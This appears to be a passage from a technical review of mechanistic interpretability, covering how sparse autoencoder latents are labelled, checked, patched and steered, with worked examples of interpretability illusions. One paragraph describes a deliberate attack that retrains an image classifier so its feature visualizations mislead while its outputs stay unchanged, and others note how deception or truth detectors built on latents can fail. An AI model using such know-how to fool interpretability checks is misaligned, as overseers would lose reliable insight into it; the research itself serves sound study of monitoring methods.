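The problem remained with harder data. The researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and examined its last few layers, which were three neurons wide. These layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced the network's answers. Any of these circuits, combined with all the earlier layers, is a circuit for the whole network.

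The test for a perfect circuit does not check what the deleted parts were doing. If a network has two pathways that can each compute XOR, a researcher can delete either one and find that the other is a perfect circuit. These results do not show how the intact network divides the work between them. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving out each component. They also considered preferring the smallest circuit, but in their experiments this did not single out one explanation, and they saw little reason to reject an entirely different explanation just for having one more node.

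## Observing which inputs activate a feature

Nobody has a list of the right features for a large trained model, so researchers usually start by finding which inputs activate a neuron or latent. They run the model on a big collection of texts or images, sort the inputs by how strongly it responded, and name it after what the top inputs have in common. If the top twenty sentences for a neuron all mention rain, researchers call it a rain neuron.

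A sparse autoencoder can have millions of latents, too many for people to label, so a language model usually labels them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The language model receives texts on which a latent is active and writes a short label. It then uses the label to predict how active the latent will be on other texts, and the correlation between its predictions and the real activations is the latent's interpretability score. The procedure does not check whether the latent affects the output.

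### Specificity and sensitivity

A latent's label can be wrong either because the latent fires on things the label does not cover or because it fails to fire on things the label does cover. Specificity here means the share of a latent's firings that occur on the named concept (machine learning papers call this precision). Sensitivity is the share of the concept's instances on which the latent fires (recall).

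Suppose 100 words out of 1,000 start with S, and a latent fires on 80 words, of which 72 start with S. Its specificity is 72/80, or 90%, and its sensitivity is 72/100, or 72%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.80.

This latent's twenty strongest activations could all be on S words, making it look perfect, if the eight non-S words that activate it do so only weakly. The 28 S words it misses cannot appear on any list of its activations, however long. Reading further down the list gives an estimate of specificity, but estimating sensitivity requires inputs chosen without looking at the latent.

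*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests how often a latent fires on new texts similar to those that activate it. For each latent, the method collects fifteen texts on which it fires, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and cuts each one to the ten tokens on either side of the firing. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models process text.) A language model then writes new texts like these, and the latent's sensitivity score is the fraction of them on which it fires. Some latents with an obvious theme had moderate or low sensitivity. In preliminary tests, also giving the language model the latent's written description made the new texts less likely to activate it, which suggests that the descriptions were misleading. The score depends on which texts the language model produces as similar ones, so a low value may mean that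 the latent misses cases of its concept, or that the new texts kept the theme but lost the detail that activates the latent.

### The same direction on different inputs

The inputs that activate a feature most strongly also depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed this for neurons in BERT's last layer. In one dataset, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 appeared to be about historical events, or perhaps just to begin with a date, but the pattern was not consistent across datasets. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

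Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the fact that any text collection contains only a small part of possible English. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is d + m, where d measures how much a sentence concerns dates and m how much it concerns music. In a collection of history articles, d goes up to 3 and m rarely exceeds 1, so the top sentences are about dates. In a collection of record reviews, the ranges are reversed, so the top sentences are about music. Each set of examples accurately shows what activates the neuron most in its own collection, but the direction has no single meaning that both sets would reveal.

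Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets to address this problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its examples from a large mixed corpus and checked that each neuron's top examples came from at least two of the corpus's parts. This helps, but the paper acknowledges that the top examples would still be misleading for a neuron whose highest activations occur only in one kind of text. The survey also reports that some directions in BERT keep a meaning across datasets, so the problem does not rule out defining features by direction, but it does mean that a label describes a direction on a particular dataset.

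Instead of searching a dataset for images that activate a neuron, researchers can generate one that activates it as strongly as possible. But Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, found that someone with access to the weights can control both the generated images and the strongest real ones. They retrained the image classifier AlexNet to keep giving the same answers while making the neurons of a chosen layer respond very strongly to images close to two target pictures. Afterwards, most groups of neurons in the layer had nearly the same strongest examples, real and generated. In the layer they examined most closely, the neurons still ranked the training images in much the same order as before. This was a deliberate attack, and ordinary training has no reason to do the same thing, but it shows that a neuron's strongest examples can change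 completely while its responses to other inputs hardly change.

### Coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues checked automatic labels on Llama 3.1 8B, using published autoencoders with 32,768 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. They began with a layer 18 latent labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", which fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. They also wrote sentences at four levels of relevance to coffee, from one about quantum fluctuations to one about a creamy cappuccino, and the latent's activation rose with each level. But its sensitivity was limited, since it did not fire on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema".

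Other latents did not match their labels:

| Automatic label | What else activates the latent | A description that fits better |
|---|---|---|
| "references to coffee" (layer 29) | "coffin" | the token "coff" |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | "morsel", "morals" | the token "mor" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | the exposure of a photograph | the word "exposure" |
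| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | "cup of poison" | whatever follows "cup of" or "drank" |

The wine-and-coffee latent does not even fire on the word "coffee" by itself.

In all four cases the latent responds consistently to something, but its label is wrong. The coffin latent might have excellent specificity if its label were "the token 'coff'". Specificity and sensitivity are properties of a latent paired with a description, so a poor score may come from a problem with either. The coffee label is probably again a result of the choice of inputs. In ordinary text, "coff" appears in "coffee" far more often than in "coffin", so a language model given the latent's strongest examples is unlikely to connect it with funerals.

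Some latents activate in ways that you would not expect from labels based on their top examples. One labelled as being about climate change fires on more than 96% of all tokens. Another, labelled "monetary values and financial information", reaches its recorded maximum only on the marker at the start of every text.

Layer 18 has five latents whose labels mention coffee or cafés. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label and expected each latent to respond most strongly to its own list. In their totals, the matching latent gave the strongest response on only two of the five lists. The latents' responses mostly do not reflect the labels' distinctions between coffee drinks, coffee culture and coffee's cultural significance.

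Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to show that failures are easy to find, and they don't estimate how common failures are. They also found abstract labels that held up, such as one for expressions of regret and sadness and another for hypothetical phrases like "would have". The study is therefore good evidence that labels need checking, but we can learn little from it about the average latent.

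### Absorption

A correctly labeled latent can still fail to activate on some inputs that fit its label. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced some of these failures to the way researchers train autoencoders.

An autoencoder's encoder computes each latent's strength from the activation vector, and its decoder adds up the latents' directions in proportion to those strengths. Chanin and colleagues made artificial 50-dimensional activation vectors from four features at right angles, each with strength 1 when present. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them exactly. The researchers then let feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, just as "short" can occur only where a word starts with S. The latent for feature 0 no longer fired when feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 had a direction that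 combined both features.

As with the red cubes, a single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions needs less total strength than two separate latents, so training favours it. The latent for feature 0 must then be inactive when both features are present. Its encoder can do this by taking the dot product of the vector with feature 0's direction minus feature 1's, which gives 1 for feature 0 alone and 1 − 1 = 0 for both. Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

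The same thing happens in language models. Chanin and colleagues tested how latents respond to the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known, mainly in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. In one autoencoder for its third layer, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most S words but not on "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S direction found by a linear probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as the main latent usually is on S words, so it contributes roughly as much of the S direction. Deleting latent 1085 weakened the model's preference for the right letter more than deleting any other latent, and this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S component first.

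The model does represent that "short" starts with S, and a probe can detect this. Defining features by direction accounts for this case, but someone who defined the feature as the set of inputs on which latent 6510 fires would wrongly conclude that "short" is an exception. This matters most for anyone who uses a latent to detect something like deceptive text, because they would take the latent not firing as evidence that the text isn't deceptive.

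Better settings do not remove the problem. Across the published autoencoders for Gemma, those that allow few latents to be active at once tended to have specific but insensitive first-letter latents, while those that allow many tended to have sensitive but less specific ones. None matched the linear probe. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. It also appeared in autoencoders that the researchers trained on two other small language models. Their measure is conservative, because it counts a case only when the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates.

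Absorption is more harmful than splitting, in which a latent divides into several in a larger dictionary. One Gemma autoencoder, for example, has separate latents for words that start with a capital L and words that start with a lowercase l, but a researcher can find both and combine them. With absorption, the main latent fails to activate on scattered words that happened to get their own latents, and a researcher can't identify those words from the main latent's examples.

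### What shapes a latent can cover

The encoder also limits which regions are possible. In a standard autoencoder, a latent computes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and applies a ReLU, so it fires on exactly the activations on one side of a hyperplane. Some autoencoders instead require the sum to exceed a learned threshold, which moves the hyperplane but does not change the region's shape. Hindupur and colleagues (2025) describe a duality between sparse autoencoders and the geometry of concepts. Walker and colleagues follow their set-up in their experiments.

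A half-space limits what a latent can detect. Suppose a layer represents the size of an object by one number, a, which is 1 for small objects, 2 for medium and 3 for large. No single ReLU latent can fire only on medium objects, because a half-line that contains 2 also contains 1 or 3. The autoencoder might have a latent for "at least medium" and another for "large", and a researcher who read the examples that activate them would not find a latent for medium objects, even though the layer represents medium size. A half-space also has no upper limit, so it cannot express the one that Black and colleagues looked for, beyond which a direction stops meaning the same thing.

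With feature 0 on the horizontal axis and feature 1 on the vertical, an ordinary S word is at (1, 0), "short" is at (1, 1), and a word with neither feature is at (0, 0). A probe could separate the S words with a vertical line at ½. The absorbed S latent's boundary is the diagonal through (0, 0) and (1, 1). Only the ordinary S words are beyond it, so the latent doesn't activate on "short".

TopK autoencoders instead keep the k latents with the largest sums on each input and set the rest to zero. With k = 1, three latents with the sums 2 − a, ½ and a − 2 would divide the sizes correctly, because the first is largest at 1, the second at 2 and the third at 3. Each latent's region is then a cell in a power diagram, the same kind of division that a ReLU layer makes of its inputs. With larger k, a region is a union of such cells. The drawback is that whether a latent fires depends on the other latents'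 sums. Adding a second topic to a text may push a latent out of the top k even though its own sum has not changed, and a researcher would see this as a loss of sensitivity.

An autoencoder latent activates on a region of activation space, such as a half-space. Because the model's earlier layers are nonlinear, a half-space there can correspond to a very complicated set of texts or images. But the choice of autoencoder limits which regions latents can represent, and therefore which input regions researchers can discover from them. If a concept occupies a region of another shape, the autoencoder will split it up or merge it with something else, and the examples will look untidy because of the autoencoder rather than the model.

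### Dictionaries built from centroids

Walker and colleagues propose keeping the autoencoder but changing its input vectors. They compared activations with centroids at the last MLP block of DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images without labels. There is no known set of correct features for such a model, so the comparison has to rely on indirect measures. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the nature of what DINOv2 perceives as unknown and adopts the linear representation hypothesis only as a working baseline.

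Walker and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Imagenette, a small and fairly easy set of photographs, then used linear probes to predict each photograph's class from the latents' responses alone. Probes on the centroid dictionary classified new photographs more accurately than probes on the activation dictionary, and more of the centroid dictionary's latents fired on those photographs. The centroid probes were also more accurate on photographs of ten dog breeds. As an illustration, the researchers took a picture of a white golf ball with black text and used each dictionary to find the eight pictures with the most similar sets of active latents. The centroid dictionary's matches were white golf balls with black text, while the activation dictionary's included both white and orange balls.

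A TopK autoencoder keeps the same number of latents on every input, so if the firings are spread over more latents, each latent fires less often on average. The centroid dictionaries can therefore have more latents that fire and still be "sparser", as the paper's abstract calls them.

These results are a reason to try centroids. Walker and colleagues also conclude that the latents are less likely to be spurious (extracted but unused), but this does not follow. A property that the model registers but never uses can recur in new photographs as reliably as any other, as the random colours did in the clothing experiment. Better prediction of Imagenette classes is not evidence of use either, because DINOv2 did not learn to predict those classes. The golf balls are only one chosen example, so they are weak evidence.

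We cannot answer the question from how the centroids are computed either, because they are centroids of a single block, and that block's output can depend on properties that no later task needs.

### Comparing latents across two models

Walker and colleagues also compared DINOv2 with its successor DINOv3. They trained autoencoders on both and, for each latent in the DINOv2 dictionary, found the highest cosine similarity with any latent in the DINOv3 dictionary. The similarities were high with centroids, but with activations a large share of latents had a best match of only about 0.4. They reason that DINOv3 refines DINOv2's features, so real features should have close matches, and they regard the latents without one as artefacts.

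The reasoning requires the two models to share axes, but separately trained networks generally do not. If the fifth neuron of one network detects fur, the fifth neuron of another need not. Even within one network, rotating the directions leaves the output unchanged if the next layer undoes the rotation, as with the word vectors of a language model.

A centroid also depends on the choice of output coordinates, because it is a sum over them. For example, a block that passes two numbers through unchanged has a Jacobian with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its centroid is (1, 1). If we rotate the block's output by 90° and let the next layer undo the rotation, the rows become (0, −1) and (1, 0), and the centroid becomes (1, −1). The two centroids are at right angles, although the complete networks compute the same function.

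The paper describes no step that aligns the two models' axes, so DINOv3 may refine what DINOv2 learned and still store it in different coordinates. But the reported similarities are too high for unrelated axes. The best match for a given vector among 10,000 random directions in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.14. The two sets of vectors therefore seem to be related, even for activations, but it is unclear whether shared features are the reason.

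The similarity between the models' centroids could have a cause other than shared features. A transformer block adds its output to its input. If the Jacobian includes that addition, it equals the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of the block's own computation. The rows of the identity matrix sum to a vector of ones in every model, so even unrelated models would have centroids with a component in common. If the rest of each centroid were as long as the vector of ones, orthogonal to it, and unrelated between the models, the centroids would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 without any shared features. An autoencoder that first subtracts the average vector would remove much of this effect, but probably not all of it.

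One check would be to repeat the comparison with an unrelated or untrained model of the same width and see whether the centroid similarities fall. Another would be to match latents by the photographs that activate them, which doesn't require the models to share axes. Until someone runs such a check, the high similarities cannot count as evidence that the centroid latents are real and the activation latents spurious. Even a proper match between latents would show only that both models extract the same property.

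### Textures and true statements

The evidence from ResNet50, an image classifier, is weaker. Walker and colleagues computed centroids at its fourth layer for pictures from two classes of a texture dataset and plotted them with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. The two textures formed separate lines, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the plot covers only one pair of classes, and the separation was judged by eye. It also needs to be compared with the same plot for activations. If the activations of the two textures separate just as clearly, the result does not favour either account of features.

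The experiment on Llama-3.1-8B does compare centroids with activations. It uses a probe from Marks and Tegmark whose direction is the difference between the average vectors of two groups of texts. Walker and colleagues built the probes at the twelfth layer from nonfactual texts, grouped by whether the model gives the last token a high or low probability. The centroid probes were better than the activation probes at telling true statements from false ones.

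Walker and colleagues infer that centroids capture the action of outputting a truthful statement instead of the concept of one. This is a large step, because the probes learned only plausibility and Llama was reading the test statements, not producing them. A simpler explanation is that true statements tend to be more plausible to a language model than false ones, so a good detector of plausibility gets many of them right. If so, the centroids carry a cleaner signal of what the model predicts will come next, which would be a real finding and a natural one for vectors computed from derivatives. But easy transfer from plausibility to truth is a worry for anyone who wants a truth detector. Separating the two signals would require testing the probes on statements that are true but surprising, or false but commonplace.

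The main text also understates the extra time needed to extract centroids. It gives a figure of around 10–15% and calls it negligible, which fits the DINOv2 timings but not the Llama ones, which were 2,329 seconds against 470. An extra half hour is tolerable for one experiment, but the slowdown matters more when training an autoencoder on a large language model, because that requires vectors from an enormous amount of text.

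### Extraction without use

Even if a latent fired on every red object and nothing else in every dataset, so that its label was exactly right, the model might still ignore colour. The networks trained on randomly coloured clothing, for example, encoded colour without needing it. Both scores compare a latent only with its inputs, so improving them cannot show how the latent affects later computation.

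Barez and colleagues describe how this problem arose with probes. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers found many properties that they could read from network activations, such as syntactic categories and sentence length, but it remained unclear what they could conclude from the presence of this information. Latents have the same limitation, although researchers don't have to decide beforehand which property to look for.

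If no latent, probe or more flexible classifier can find a property in a layer, later layers cannot get it from there, provided that the classifier was good enough and the inputs varied enough. Observation can also help researchers choose what to test. But how strongly a latent responds is a poor guide to its importance. Ronge and colleagues cite Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who studied latents in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found that a latent's activation on a text correlated much less with the effect of deleting it than a rough estimate of that effect did.

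## Changing a feature to see what it does

Under a functional definition, a property is a feature only if it affects what the network does. Researchers cannot establish this by watching activations, so they change the numbers that represent the property and see whether the output changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) separates the task of explaining what makes a component activate from that of explaining its downstream effects, and the two explanations of one latent often differ. An effect on the output can also mislead, because the change may make the network do something it never does on ordinary inputs.

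### Deleting, patching and steering

Deleting a component shows whether the output changes without it. Suppose two neurons, a and b, both have the value 1 for red objects and 0 for blue ones, and the network answers "red" when a + b exceeds 0.5. Deleting either neuron leaves a total of 1 for red objects, so the answer stays the same. A researcher who deleted one neuron at a time would conclude that the network uses neither, although it answers "blue" to everything when both are deleted.

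Deletion can also make an uninformative component look important. Suppose neuron k has the value 5 on every input, and the network answers "red" when a + k exceeds 5.5. Setting k to zero turns every answer to "blue", but k carries no information about the input. Replacing k with its average over inputs avoids this mistake, because the average is also 5.

Patching inserts a value that the network produced on another input, so it tests whether a difference between two inputs passes through the component. Researchers can patch in either direction. With neurons a and b and a threshold of 0.5, putting neuron a's value for a red object into the run on a blue object changes the answer to "red", but putting its value for a blue object into the run on a red one changes nothing. Neuron a is therefore sufficient for the answer "red" but not necessary. If the threshold is 1.5, the network needs both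 neurons and the results are reversed. Joshi and colleagues therefore support Heimersheim and Nanda's recommendation to test both directions.

Steering adds a chosen amount to a feature's activation, which can push it beyond any value that real inputs produce. If the activation a is always between 0 and 1 and a later neuron computes ReLU(a − 3), adding 5 to a switches that neuron on, although no real input could. This shows how later layers would respond to such a value. That may be enough for someone who wants to control the model, but the network never responds this way to its actual inputs.

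Patching comes closest of the three to testing Walker and colleagues' definition, because it varies the representation within the range that real inputs produce.

### One explanation, two tests

Researchers have tested the same explanations both ways. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, then scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, the best 0.6%.

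Huang and colleagues first treated each explanation as a set of strings. They had GPT-3.5 supply 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation, and these were used in test sentences. They also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fitted their explanations, and only 50% of the strings they fired on fitted. Because Huang and colleagues treat the explanation as a prediction of when the neuron fires, they report these shares as a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, with an average F1 score of 0.56. A neuron for "days of the week", for example, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

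GPT-4's scores didn't reflect these errors because each was based on only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". A random excerpt hardly ever contains "2001", so the mistake rarely lowers the score.

Huang and colleagues then tested the explanations as causal claims. If a neuron represents years, then setting it to its value on "The year after 2000 is" while the model processes "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. Their tasks included converting miles to kilometres, choosing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. In each layer, they swapped the values of the neurons whose explanations best matched the relevant concept, starting with the top 1% and working up to the whole layer. They compared the results with those for randomly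 chosen neurons and for neurons chosen because they fired almost only on the relevant tokens.

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by their written explanations had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons with explanations about numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the relevant tokens accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. Activations therefore helped to locate the neurons that mattered, but the written explanations lost much of that information.

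The swap is a demanding test for a single neuron. If a hundred neurons jointly represent the year, changing one moves the layer's activations only slightly, and the answer will probably stay the same. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, and they doubt that neurons are the right unit of analysis. This fits the view that features are directions spread over many neurons, but it does not show that the model ignores individual neurons.

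Explanations are also worded vaguely, so it is unclear which inputs they cover. One explanation reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to". Anyone who defines a feature as an input region and describes that region in words has to decide which inputs such phrases cover, and the scores depend on that decision.

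### Describing a latent by its effects

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes features by their effects on the model's output. One feature activates mainly on sentences about business competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which would not be clear from either alone.

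Researchers compared three sources of material for describing a feature. The standard source is the texts that activate the feature most strongly. The second is the logit lens, which skips any remaining layers, multiplies the feature's direction by the model's word vectors, and lists the words with the highest scores. The third is the words whose scores change most when researchers amplify the feature while the model reads random prompts. In each case, a language model turned the material into a description.

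The researchers then tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two other features chosen at random. A language model then judged which of the three sets of texts fitted the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

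The tests covered 4,160 latents from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, along with 2,560 neurons from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1 8B. Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test and worse on the output test than those from the two output-based methods, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. For latents in Gemma-2's residual stream, the activation-based descriptions passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% for the output-based methods. Combining all the sources gave the best results on both tests for almost every kind of feature. This should have helped much less if what activates a feature always had the same meaning as its effect on the output.

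To see how often the meanings agree, Gur-Arieh and colleagues read the descriptions of 100 Gemma latents, comparing those based on activating texts with those based on the logit lens:

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| The output description is a broader version of the input one | 23% |
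| No clear relation | 13% |

The 41% is a rough figure because the researchers judged similarity themselves. It applies only to latents with good descriptions, since the sample left out any whose descriptions failed either test.

Some latents seem to have an output role and no input role. An autoencoder's "dead" latents never fire on the dataset, and in some of Gemma-2's autoencoders they make up 29% of all latents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead latents and used their output descriptions, or the words those descriptions were based on, to write prompts that might activate them. The prompts activated 62% of the latents in the residual stream but only 9% of those in MLP layers. About three quarters of the successes came from a prompt with a single token after the start-of-text marker. A latent that fires only on such an unusual prompt is not strictly dead, but this does not show that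 it has a role when the model reads ordinary text.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each latent a separate number for each role. They started from the 20 words that the logit lens ranks highest for the latent's direction. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also among these 20 words. For the output score, they steered the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and found the word on the list that the model then ranked highest. If that word has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V words, its value is

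(1 − r/V) p

and the output score is this value minus the corresponding value without steering. With a vocabulary of 256,000 words, even a rank of 1,000 multiplies the probability by 0.996, so the output score is nearly the same as the probability that steering adds to the word.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents per layer in Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B (2,600 and 4,200 latents, respectively). In the first half of the layers, input scores were typically high and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. Few latents scored high on both. They show this in a scatter plot, where most points lie close to one axis or the other, but don't give a percentage.

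Two latents illustrate the input and output roles. Latent 9508 in layer 8 fires on words such as "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering strongly with it makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Latent 8827 in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering moderately with it makes the model mention a girl's hair in a fluent sentence. The few latents that score high on both tend to promote words that often follow the ones that activate them. For example, one that fires on "contact" makes the model write "lenses".

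The separation is partly a result of how the scores work. A language model predicts the next word, and a word seldom follows itself. A useful latent that promotes "hair" should therefore be active just before "hair", not on it, which gives it an input score of zero even if it fires on a consistent set of texts. A latent that detects French sentences and promotes French words could also score zero if the particular words differ. A latent with a low input score can therefore still have a clear input region. This may explain why Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who compared descriptions instead of exact words, found agreement much more often.

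The output score has a similar limit, because the steering adds ten times the largest latent activation on the prompt, which is far beyond the latent's ordinary range. A high score shows that the direction can control the output, but the latent might still have little influence at the strengths that occur in real texts.

For control, the score is useful. When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with output scores of at least 0.9, the average number of words from the latent's list in a steered text rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Random subsets of the same size gave no significant improvement. They also ran the instruction-following version of Gemma-2 9B on AxBench, a benchmark that had ranked steering with latents well below simpler methods. It scores texts on whether they include the concept, read fluently and follow the instruction:

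| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as the benchmark first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain from filtering latents, measured against the benchmark's original figures. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They suggest that the rerun may have differed from the original figures because they sampled different instructions, or because the language model that judges the texts is unstable. The filter also removes concepts whose latents fail it, so the filtered average covers an easier set. There is good evidence that output scores help in choosing latents for steering, but weaker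 evidence that they close the gap with other methods.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports a related weakness in the usual way of choosing latents, which is to rank them by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour and keep the top few. Across several tasks and steering methods, this did not pick the most effective set. Latents whose directions were similar to a probe's direction for the behaviour tended to steer about as well as the top-ranked ones. Feature splitting would explain this, since several latents may each represent part of one property and the ranking may miss some of them.

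### An effect through a dormant pathway

A successful patch can also mislead, even when the patched value comes from a real input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a direction can change the output as though a feature had changed, although the network does not use that direction to represent the feature. The patch has this effect by activating a normally dormant pathway.

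Suppose a layer has three numbers, and for any input x, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, so it equals x, and that value comes entirely from h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, even though h₁ also equals x. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is zero for every input.

We now patch the direction (1, 1, 0), which leaves out h₃. When x is 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1), and their component along this direction is (½, ½, 0). When x is 5, the activations are (5, 0, 5), and the component is (2½, 2½, 0). Replacing the first component with the second changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as when x is 5.

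This result wrongly suggests that the network represents x along (1, 1, 0). Patching only h₁ or only h₂ leaves the output at 1. The patch along (1, 1, 0) works because it uses information about x in h₁, which does not affect the output, to change h₂, which does. Deleting the direction also makes it look necessary, since removing the component along (1, 1, 0) from (1, 0, 1) leaves (½, −½, 1) and the output falls from 1 to 0.

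This matters most when researchers search for the direction whose patches have the largest effect, as Geiger and colleagues did with rotations of activation space. The direction (1, 1, 0) scores as well as h₃, so the size of the effect gives no reason to prefer the real route. One sign of trouble in the example is that h₂ becomes 2, a value that no input produces. In a large model, a small unnatural change spread over thousands of numbers would be much harder to notice. Makelov and colleagues look for additional evidence that would show a patched subspace is faithful to the model, rather than rejecting patching.

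Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the technical definition of an illusion, so a method for detecting illusions may reject good explanations. The example gives some reason to worry about this. The layer's activations vary along (1, 0, 1) as x changes, and it would be natural to say that the layer encodes x in that direction, even though half of the direction consists of h₁, which the output ignores. Including an ignored part is therefore not enough to disqualify a direction. The direction (1, 1, 0) is a problem because its whole effect goes through a number that is otherwise always zero.

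Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated. The choice of test inputs can make a difference. Suppose other inputs do use h₂, to store a second property z, so that the activations are (x, z, x). Patching (1, 1, 0) from an input with x = 1 and z = 3 into one with x = 1 and z = 0 gives (2½, 1½, 1) and raises the output from 1 to 4, although x is the same in both. A test that varied z would show that the direction does not represent x alone. Broader tests reduce the problem but do not remove it, because they do not help if the pathway is dormant on every input the researcher can find. Wu and colleagues credit the original examples with advancing the field.

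### Building the effect into the definition

Researchers can make a feature's effect part of the search, rather than finding candidate features first and testing their effects afterwards. Braun and colleagues did this in 2024 by changing the training objective of a sparse autoencoder. A standard sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild the activation vector. Theirs puts the rebuilt vector back into the model, runs the remaining layers, and is trained to keep the model's output probabilities the same.

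Suppose that in the two-neuron network x₁ varies between 3 and 13 and x₂ between 0 and 1. Both neurons are always on, so the activations are (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) and the output is 2x₂. If a dictionary can have only one direction, the direction that best reconstructs the activations is close to (1, 1), because x₁ varies most. It keeps x₁, which does not affect the output, and loses x₂. A dictionary trained on the output would learn (1, −1), which keeps x₂ and reproduces the output exactly. Training on the output therefore leaves out properties that the network extracts but does not use, which is also what Walker and colleagues aim to do with their centroids.

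Braun and colleagues reported that their autoencoders explained more of a model's performance than standard ones, with fewer latents in total and fewer active at a time, and were no harder to interpret. But the dictionary may preserve the output even if later layers compute it differently. In the three-number layer, it could rebuild (x, 0, x) as (0, x/2, 0). The output would still be x, but it would come through the dormant h₂. To limit such changes, Braun and colleagues also trained a version that must reproduce the activations of later layers.

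A different approach uses the Jacobian from a layer to the output scores, which includes the layers in between. The logit lens skips those layers, which makes it a poor approximation early in a model. Multiplying the Jacobian by a direction gives the change in each score for a small step in that direction. Barez and colleagues list a Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, alongside the logit lens as a way to understand intermediate representations. They describe it as a method for decoding "computational dispositions".

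In principle, such a lens can reveal effects on different outputs that cancel out in a centroid. But derivatives only describe small steps. In the earlier network with n₁, n₂ and a later neuron m = ReLU(n₁ − n₂ − 1), m is off at activations (0.6, 0.2), and its derivative is zero in every direction. Yet adding 1 to n₁ raises m to 0.4. A researcher who relied on the Jacobian there would conclude that n₁ has no influence on m, which is true for small steps, while one who steered n₁ by 1 would correctly conclude that it does.

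### Which claims each kind of evidence supports

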